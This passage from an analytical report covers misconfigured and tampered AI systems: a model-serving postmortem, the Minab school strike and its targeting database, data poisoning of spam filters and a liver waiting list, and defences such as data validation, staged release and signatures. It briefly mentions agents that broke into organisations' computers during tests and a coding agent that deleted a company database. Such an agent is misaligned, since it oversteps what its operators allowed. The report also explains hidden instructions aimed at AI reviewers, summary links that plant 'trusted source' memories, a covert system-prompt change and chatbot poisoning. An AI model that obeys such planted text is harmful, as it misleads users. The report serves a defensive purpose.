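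A misconfigured language model can be harder to diagnose, because its answers vary even when everything works. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained why its Claude models had sometimes given worse answers in August and early September of that year. The models themselves had not changed. The faults were in the systems that ran them:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16%.
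- On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally chose words that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- Also on 25 August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

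The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different servers. The routing also tended to send a user's later requests to the same kind of server, so one person could get many poor answers while a colleague got none. Users' complaints contradicted each other. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

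Anthropic's ordinary tests did not show the decline clearly. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Some complaints therefore went unexplained for weeks. After finding the causes, the company corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and added tests, including one for unexpected characters.

A wrong digit is harder to spot than stray Thai characters. If a bank used a language model to copy incomes from payslips, one badly chosen token could turn 3,500 into 8,500, and the sentence around it would read normally. The payslip, the prompt and the model would all be correct, so the bank could find the cause only with records from the company that ran the model.

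With agents, a wrong setting can also have effects outside the system. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' computers during misconfigured security tests.

### The attack on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children.

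The number of missiles is also uncertain. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Just Security, a legal publication, reports three impacts. It says the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and the second hit that room.

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By 11 March, newspapers had reported that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with two sources. Fox News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the attack. In May, Centcom's head told Congress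 that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

The Pentagon has still not published the results. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times reported, citing sources, that officials intended to wait at least until after the US elections. Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from satellite images and anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

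### How an old record became a target

The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Straight Arrow News, images from 2013 show the school and the base inside the same compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times describes an image from 2018 with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The naval base, less than 100 yards away, remained in use (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

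The main US targeting database, MIDB, still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. This was a data error, because the classification had once been right and nobody had updated it. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

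In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and wrote a note about them in a tool that was not connected to the main database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose the targets. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, and that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The missing connection was a misconfiguration, and because of it the military had the correct information for almost seven years but still used the wrong classification.

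Before the war, staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, made by Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces (CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). It combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff plan attacks in a single program. Officials told Bloomberg that the school site came out of this process as one of the targets recommended for the first day.

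The role of AI within Maven is less clear. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, part of the system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account establishes that a language model selected the school, and a wrong database entry could have put it on the list without a language model's involvement.

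### The pace and the missing checks

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that the government's demand for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in several minutes. The New Indian Express, which summarised Bloomberg's findings, adds that officers had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. If that means four days, a single team working around the clock would have had less than six minutes per target, though several teams working at once would have had longer.

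Several people could still have stopped the attack, because proposed targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to Bloomberg's sources, confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. Review by several people offers little protection if they all rely on the same old record, because their judgments are not independent. The three radiologists who examined forged tumours similarly all relied on the same altered scans.

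Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a detailed review in which an imagery specialist could have compared old and new pictures, but military experts told the outlet it was unclear whether anyone had requested one. Target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence, is optional. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unknown whether Centcom carried it out.

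No specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the school. Such a review had become routine, though it was not compulsory. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether a review would have raised doubts, but the specialists map civilian surroundings, so they would at least have had a reason to look for a school.

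According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts to verify the information again. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later, so much of the intelligence for the opening attacks was over ten years old. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

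CNN's account is hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Bloomberg's sources describe. Perhaps the commanders saw the warnings and the reviewers below them did not. Or perhaps everyone saw them but assumed an old record of a fixed military base was probably still right. That assumption may hold for most bases, but when hundreds of records carry the same warning, nobody can tell from the warning which of them describes a school.

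### Whether the data or the system failed

In the commentary that also discussed the sepsis model, Santoro argues that Minab was a failure of information. The database contained an outdated classification, and a person consulting it would have reached the same conclusion as the software. He therefore holds the analysts, database managers and verification procedures responsible. He wants better intelligence and more frequent updates, since limiting the use of AI would not have corrected the record.

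Officials quoted by the New York Times in March also thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the attack probably reflected a common human error in war. Semafor's sources, who include former officials, likewise blame people rather than AI. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military without comparing old and new satellite images.

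A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of that data.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry agree that the data were wrong, but they also blame the way people used the system. They told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir's denial does not contradict them, because software can work as the contract requires while its users believe it does more. A record's age can go unchecked if analysts think the software checks it and the company thinks the analysts do.

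Santoro is right that the error came before any AI. His claim about a human reader is weaker, because it assumes that this reader would have looked only at the classification. The 2019 analyst looked at the site itself and saw that it had changed. A reader with an hour to spare could have opened a recent satellite image or searched for public information about the school, of which there was a fair amount. Santoro also wrote in June, before CNN reported the warnings. If that report is accurate, commanders had access to information suggesting that the record might be out of date.

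The warnings also make it less clear that the software was to blame. If the platform flagged old records and commanders approved the targets anyway, the decisive failure was theirs. Aydogan and Straight Arrow News do not say that the platform that issued the alerts was Maven, so Maven's users may have waited for warnings that appeared in a different program. A slower process also might not have saved the school. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification, even though US forces did not have a list of 1,000 targets to get through.

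On the present evidence, the school was on the list because of the outdated record and the missing connection, and it stayed there because of haste and skipped checks. There is little evidence that an AI model made an error of its own. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, holds the command responsible and sees no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime.

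The Pentagon presumably has records that could settle much of the dispute. Maven's logs might show who opened the file on the school, for how long, which images they viewed and whether a warning was on the screen. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in mid-July that leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review that helps establish such facts.

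### Changes since the attack

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works without knowing how many wrong records it missed and how many correct ones it flagged.

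Some targeting experts propose automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This might have caught the error in Minab if the map showed the school, because the map does not depend on the military's records. But an enemy who knew about the check could mark a barracks as a school on the map. A rule of always following the map would then protect the barracks, so reviewers would still need recent images of the site.

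Neither remedy would have corrected the database. To do that, the military would have to connect the tools analysts use for their notes to the records commanders use, and assign someone to act on each note. Centcom later restored a handful of the civilian-harm positions it had cut, according to Straight Arrow News. The reports on the new Maven function do not mention a rule that prevents commanders from approving a target while a warning about its age is still open.

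## Reported tampering, and attempts to count it

The people behind the best-documented cases of tampering did not need to know how a model worked. Doctors made false entries about patients, spammers clicked a button, and companies added a sentence to a link.

### False entries for a liver waiting list

In 2012 it emerged that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, had falsified patient data to obtain livers for their own patients. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries, ranks liver patients largely by their MELD score. At the time, this was a fixed formula with three blood values:

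score = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, so the rules set it to the maximum of 4.0 for anyone who had needed dialysis twice in the past week.

Suppose a patient has a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0, which give her a score of 15. If her doctor falsely reports two sessions of dialysis, her score rises to 28, and she moves ahead of many sicker patients. The doctors in Göttingen reported dialysis that had never taken place. Such false entries are hard to spot in the allocation data because many people with liver failure do need dialysis. An anonymous caller prompted the investigation, and inspectors later found serious violations at several other hospitals.

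The formula was public, and the hospital that gained from a high score also supplied the data. In 2015 a court acquitted the surgeon in the Göttingen case, partly because such false reports were not a crime when they were made.

### Spam votes and hidden sentences

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as spam or as wanted. Elie Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as wanted, a form of data poisoning that uses false labels. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how much extra spam reached users, and Google could count only the attempts it noticed.

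In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers on a public preprint server, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions requested a favourable review and were in white or tiny type, a method some job applicants use in their CVs. One author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using a language model to do their work. But a hidden request to include some odd word would have exposed those reviewers without earning the paper any praise.

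Microsoft (2026) found companies doing something similar to people's AI assistants. Many websites now have an AI summary button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request to summarise the page already typed in. On some sites, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant followed the instruction, it stored this as if it were the user's own preference, which could affect its answers on a different subject weeks later.

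Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The companies didn't need much skill, because free software adds such a button to a website.

The figure of 31 covers only attempts in emails Microsoft could see, so it leaves out buttons that nobody sent by email. It also doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported.

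### An unauthorised change to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political topic. It said the change had bypassed its code review, and promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

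The prompt is a setting, but this change counts as tampering because the person who made it wanted to alter the answers and had no permission. The same words would have been company policy if a manager had approved them. xAI's statement is the only evidence outsiders have.

Users noticed the change within hours because the subject appeared in Grok's answers to unrelated questions. A more careful saboteur would have limited the instruction to questions about South Africa, where a slanted answer looks like an ordinary mistake or opinion.

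### Whether the Pravda network has changed chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few readers, with one of the English sites averaging 955 visitors a month, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems. The American Sunlight Project named this tactic "LLM grooming", but its researchers write only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If the network's owners publish as much as they can without caring who reads it, the articles are propaganda but not tampering.

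The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5%.

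| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each entered eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda page | 12% | 8% |

The two tests differ much more in how often the chatbots repeated a false claim than in how often they linked to the network. Differences in prompts and grading probably explain much of the gap in repeated claims. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to produce disinformation, which sometimes included instructions meant to get around the chatbot's restrictions. If every request of the third type had succeeded and no ordinary question had, the overall rate would still have been about 33%. Some ordinary questions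 did produce false answers, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network. But because the overall rate includes requests for disinformation, it is a poor measure of the risk to someone who only wants to know whether a story is true. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning.

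NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some users do have an agenda and that propagandists do use chatbots to write false stories. It adds that a later test will often give a different result because fact-checks have since appeared and companies have changed their models. Both points are fair, but a test of whether chatbots will write propaganda on request measures misuse by the user, which can happen without any tampering by the Pravda network.

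Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots link to Pravda pages because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for one of these subjects finds mainly unreliable pages. All 34 answers with links to the network came from ten prompts about obscure details, half of which came from NewsGuard. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links. Almost all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers used them to support a false claim.

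The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompt. This inference is weak because false records in the poisoning experiments had the most effect where few honest ones contradicted them, so a deliberate campaign would also do best on obscure subjects. A data void explains why a false page reaches the answer, but not why someone wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument about intent. The network copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it, whereas someone who wanted to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on them. They describe their study as preliminary and do not rule out a campaign aimed at particular gaps.

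A more direct test would ask a chatbot the same questions twice, once with the network's sites blocked from its search. If the false answers disappeared when the sites were blocked, the network caused them; otherwise, the chatbot was getting the claims elsewhere, perhaps from the Russian outlets the network copies. Pravda articles can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes X users attach to posts.

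Newer results are more favourable to the chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots in July. This time they used only neutral questions and questions that assumed the story was true. The chatbots refuted the story about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack and others, who found more inaccurate answers where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This fits the idea of data voids.

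### Pravda articles in training data

These tests mostly show what chatbots find when they search the web. The chatbots NewsGuard tested cited articles that were weeks old, so the models had probably not learned them in training. A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches at any time but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl. Many developers take training data from this public archive of web pages. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that the training data of language models are already compromised.

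Developers filter the archive before they use it, so an article's presence there doesn't show that a model was trained on it. DFRLab tested a large version of Llama 3.1 by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT, which appeared at least 17 times in the archive. But it could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not test whether any model has learned them.

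DFRLab also cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a large model. But no other text contradicted their backdoor, whereas false stories about Ukraine have to compete with a great deal of other reporting. Here, 250 documents would probably have much less effect, and 40,000 may or may not be enough. A Pravda story on an obscure subject could still have very little other reporting to compete with.

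Some developers have acted without waiting for an answer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data, along with other sources of Russian state propaganda.

### Asking the people who run the systems

Researchers could also ask possible victims how common tampering is. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems, and ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. These answers show what the interviewees worried about, which is a poor guide to whether their systems had been tampered with.

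For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks that had occurred as well as about their concerns. A sample of that size can miss rare events. If one organisation in a hundred had suffered a particular attack and knew about it, there would still be about a 25% chance that none of the 139 reported it. Grosse and colleagues later asked 271 practitioners what an attacker could realistically access, and found that researchers often assume more access to models and data than attackers would have in practice. Members of the group also combined published reports with cases they had collected themselves, and found only 32 security incidents involving AI.

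Companies that sell security, certification or AI services have sponsored much larger surveys with much higher figures. The figures in the table come from Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026), Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* and Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026).

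| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMS.online | 3,001 security managers in the US and UK | Data poisoning of AI models | 26% |
| BSI | 1,287 managers and executives in nine countries | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| IBM | 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders | 80% |
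| Paligo | 411 business leaders in Europe and the US | An investigation that found outdated retrieved information | 27% |

BSI, the British standards body, ran its survey in August 2026. According to Mynavi News, "failure" included invented facts, wrong information given to customers, unsuitable chatbot replies and agents that did not work as intended. Almost any company that uses a chatbot has seen one of these, so the share reporting a failure would be just as high without any tampering. *Human by Design* (2026), a later BSI report, gives the 75% figure without this definition, and a reader could easily take it for something more serious. Of the companies with a failure, 30% said it had led to a security breach. That is about 22% of the whole sample, and a breach need not involve altered data either. IBM's definition is similarly broad, covering wrong decisions, exposed data and agent failures.

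The survey for ISMS.online used a much narrower term, and DataCentreNews UK describes the 26% as attacks that corrupt training data. If that description is taken literally, about 780 of the 3,001 managers work for organisations hit by such attacks. This is hard to believe when Grosse and colleagues could collect only 32 incidents, even if most victims keep quiet. Only 20% reported a deepfake or cloning incident, even though a fraudster can attempt one with a phone call and a short recording. Some managers probably counted any bad data in an AI system as poisoning.

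### How a survey can be too high and too low at once

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 organisations whether anyone has tampered with the data of an AI system. It has happened to 20 of them, but only five know and answer yes. Of the other 980, a tenth (98) have had some trouble with bad data and answer yes because the question sounds like a description of it. The survey therefore reports a rate of 10.3%, about five times the true rate of 2%, while missing 15 of the 20 real cases.

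Survey respondents can report incidents accurately only if someone in their organisation keeps track of them. AI, Data & Analytics Network reported that in BSI's 2025 survey, 32% of organisations had a process for logging problems with AI tools and 29% had one for managing incidents. By August 2026, the share with a process for managing incidents had risen to 47%. If more companies keep records, reported incidents will rise even if the systems fail no more often.

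A company that knows an AI application gave a wrong answer may not know the cause. In Paligo's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation could always tell which version of a source an AI application had used. Without that information, an investigator can't distinguish an outdated price list from one that somebody altered. Paligo, which chose the survey's questions, sells software for managing such documents, and its chief executive says that most AI errors are "content problems". Security companies also choose the questions in the surveys they sponsor, and they tend to find attacks.

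### Counting incidents from news reports

Incident databases don't depend on memory because they collect cases from published reports, but they have no fixed unit for what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database lists the whole Pravda network as a single incident, number 968, with 27 reports and the word "allegedly" in its title. It also lists a coding agent's deletion of a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, counts 179 new incident numbers between August and October 2026. The largest category was agents acting on outside systems without permission, so the increase is weak evidence about data tampering.

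The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and summarise news stories. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies involved as more than 50, but Microsoft had counted 31 companies, and 50 was the number of requests. Another entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), covers a security company's survey. Adding up the entries would count that survey as one event, although it describes attacks on many organisations that may already have their own entries.

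Journalists also favour what is new or strange. If a forged payslip gets past a bank's credit model, the bank will probably record the loss as ordinary loan fraud, and no one will report it as an AI incident. The most common forms of tampering may therefore be the ones that such databases miss most often.

### Simple tricks and unseen attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that researchers have concentrated on the wrong attacks. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most raise a model's error.) They examined phishing pages that a security firm's image-based detector had trouble classifying. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and there was no sign of careful calculation.

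The cases in this section fit that view. The doctors in Göttingen needed to know one rule about dialysis, and the companies that Microsoft found could install a free plug-in. People who can get what they want with simple tricks have little reason to try anything more difficult. The argument is weaker where those tricks have stopped working, because an attacker with enough at stake may then try a harder method.

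The tampering people catch tends to be clumsy. The campaigns Google noticed were large, and users noticed the tampering with Grok because the chatbot changed the subject. The owner of a language model with a backdoor may never have a reason to look for it. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common.

A bank can estimate how much tampering it would have to miss for tampering to be as common as ordinary data errors. Suppose it confirms 300 data errors and 10 cases of tampering in a year, and it finds half of all its errors. It then has 600 errors in total, so it would have to miss 590 of 600 cases of tampering. That is implausible for forged payslips, which often come to light when a borrower stops paying, but more plausible for tampering that causes no visible loss, such as altering a file to get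 a slightly better interest rate.

The bank could find out by checking a random sample of its files, including those that nobody has complained about. If it compared the income in 1,000 approved applications with the employers' records and found no forgeries, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. No such procedure exists for a backdoor in a model trained on billions of web pages, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to compare.

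## Tests of safeguards

A bank can learn from a random audit how many of its past decisions rested on false data. To prevent such decisions, it needs safeguards that act earlier, each of which catches only some causes. The cheapest are automatic checks on incoming data.

### Automatic checks on incoming data

In 2019, Google engineers introduced TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that checks data before a model learns from them. As *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) describes it, developers write down what they expect of the data in a schema, and the tool compares each new batch with it. For the loan model, the schema might contain these rules:

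- Monthly income is a number between 0 and 20,000, and at least 98% of files contain it.
- The number of credit cards is a whole number.
- Employment status is one of six permitted codes.

An income of 42,000 breaks the first rule, so the bank can correct the figure before the model scores the applicant. The rule works equally well whether the cause was a typing slip, a wrong mapping or a careless forgery.

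Limits on single values do not catch every unit error. Suppose a payroll firm starts sending weekly pay instead of monthly pay. An income of 3,000 becomes 692, which is within the permitted range. The bank has to compare the new batch with earlier ones to find this fault. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) calls this inter-batch validation. It can reveal a shift in the statistics or a change in how a field is written, such as "true" and "false" where the model expects 1 and 0.

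How easily the bank notices the shift depends on how many applicants it affects. Suppose monthly incomes have an average of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500. In a batch of 1,000 applicants, the average typically varies by about 47 through chance. If the payroll firm employs 20% of the applicants, its mistake lowers the average by 462, which the bank would easily notice. If it employs 1% of them, the average falls by only 23, which is less than the typical chance variation. The bank could still find the fault by comparing each payroll firm's figures with that firm's past figures.

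Checks take little computing time, but people have to deal with the false alarms. A bank that runs one check a day on each of 100 features, with a false alarm rate of 1% per check, averages one false alarm a day. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that on real production data, existing tools raised many false alarms about text fields and often needed a person to step in. Its method reduces these alarms by inferring the usual pattern of machine-generated text, such as two letters followed by six digits, from a large store of past data.

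*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a method that automatically writes rules for checking a regular data feed, based on the feed's history. In a test by its developers on 2,000 production pipelines, the method was substantially better at finding faulty data than a range of commercial tools, and it worked well with as little as seven days of history. The test did not measure how many wrong decisions the method would prevent.

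A check that compares new data with past data also needs the past data to be correct. If a mapping has been wrong since the bank installed it, the wrong values look normal and there is no change for the check to detect.

Companies that retrain a model automatically can't replace these checks with the model's test score, because a bug that corrupted the training data has probably corrupted the test records too (*Moving Fast With Broken Data*, 2023).

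### Why a check for mistakes misses a forger

Suppose the bank flags every income above 7,500, which is three spreads above the average. It tests this rule by multiplying 100 ordinary incomes by 12, and the rule catches nearly all of them. The bank might conclude that the rule is almost perfect.

An income of 4,600 entered by a forger is only slightly more than one spread above the average. To catch him, the bank would have to lower its limit to 4,600, which would also flag about 14% of honest applicants if incomes follow a bell curve. No limit can separate the forger from honest applicants, because many of them really earn the amount he entered.

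A comparison with an independent source, such as the tax office, could still catch him, but it costs more and fails if the source is out of date.

The bank could get a more realistic measure by giving the rules to an employee and asking her to get 100 bad applications past them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defences in this way. They note that few do so thoroughly, because it is difficult and time-consuming.

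### Releasing a change in stages

Engineers can't write a rule for every possible fault, so they often try a new model, table or setting on a small share of users first. They extend the change to everyone if the results look right, and otherwise return to the last version that worked.

Suppose the bank decides 10,000 applications a day, approves 60% of them and sends 1% through a new version. The new version should approve about 60 of its 100 applications a day, give or take five. If a wrong mapping cuts that to 30, the bank will notice on the first day. By then about 30 people will have wrongly lost a loan, compared with 3,000 if every application had gone through the new version. A fault that lowers the approval rate to 57% would take about eleven days to distinguish from chance. A fault that approves the wrong people without changing the rate might not show until those borrowers stop repaying.

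Staged release works best against misconfiguration and data errors that arrive with an update. Cloudflare's oversized feature file, for instance, would probably have crashed only a few servers if the company had tried it on those first. Staged release does little against a backdoor, since the new model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. It also does nothing about errors that the old and new versions share.

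The main drawback of a trial is delay. A lender can wait a week for a new model, but a bot detector that needs fresh data every five minutes has only seconds for a trial. Returning to an earlier version requires one that worked and a record of which one it was. Restoring the old software does not correct the decisions and records that the faulty version produced.

The evidence for staged release comes mainly from incidents in which a fault reached everyone at once. These incidents show the damage that a staged release could have limited, but they can't be used to estimate how many faults a staged release would miss.

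### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature reveals changes made to data after somebody has vouched for them. The payroll firm's software calculates a fingerprint of each payslip, a short string that changes if any digit changes. It uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which the bank checks with a matching public key. If the applicant has changed 3,500 to 4,600, the check fails.

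A provenance record can protect a file's whole history in a similar way. Each entry gives the change, the time and the person responsible, along with the fingerprint of the previous entry. Rewriting an old entry breaks the chain, which an auditor with a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect. The record also helps with honest mistakes by showing when a wrong value appeared and which other files came by the same route.

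A valid signature proves where the data came from, but the data can still be false. If a payroll clerk mistypes a salary as 42,000, the firm signs that figure and the bank's check succeeds. The signature also stays valid if the bank loads a yearly salary into the monthly field. An employee with access to the signing key can sign a false payslip for a friend. The doctors in Göttingen could have signed every invented dialysis session, because reporting dialysis was their job. Signatures would at least have shown investigators which doctor made each entry.

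The same limit applies to training data. Fingerprints on a collection of web pictures show that a picture has not changed since the publisher recorded its fingerprint, but the picture may already have been harmful then. Vassilev and colleagues suggest cleaning a data set before protecting it in this way. Signing it before cleaning would also protect any poisoned data it contains.

Asking where data came from can help even when the data is unsigned, as it did for the research agents that audited data sets before using them.

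Digital signatures take little computing, but every payroll firm, hospital or sensor operator that supplies data has to sign it, protect its keys and replace any that are stolen. Paper payslips and old records have no signature, so for years a bank will also need another way to check them.

### Limiting what false training records can do

Other safeguards deal with false records that reach the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method in which developers train the model with and without a given record and discard the record if it lowers accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues developed a related defence for regression. It fits a line, keeps the records closest to the line, fits a new line to those records and repeats until the selection stops changing.

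These methods can remove typing errors as well as tampering, since they select records only by their effect or fit. They can also remove accurate records of unusual people. A real seasonal worker's record may fit the line as badly as an invented one, and a model trained without such records will probably make poor decisions about these workers. The methods work less well against careful attackers, who may add only a few backdoor records that fit well and leave accuracy unchanged. Cleaning succeeds more often when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

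A certified defence provides a proof that a limited number of false records cannot change a decision, so nobody has to search for them. Suppose a bank divides its 10,000 loan files into 101 parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on each applicant. If 71 vote to approve and 30 to refuse, an attacker has to change at least 21 votes to reverse the result. Each added record goes to only one model, so 20 false records cannot reverse it, whatever they contain.

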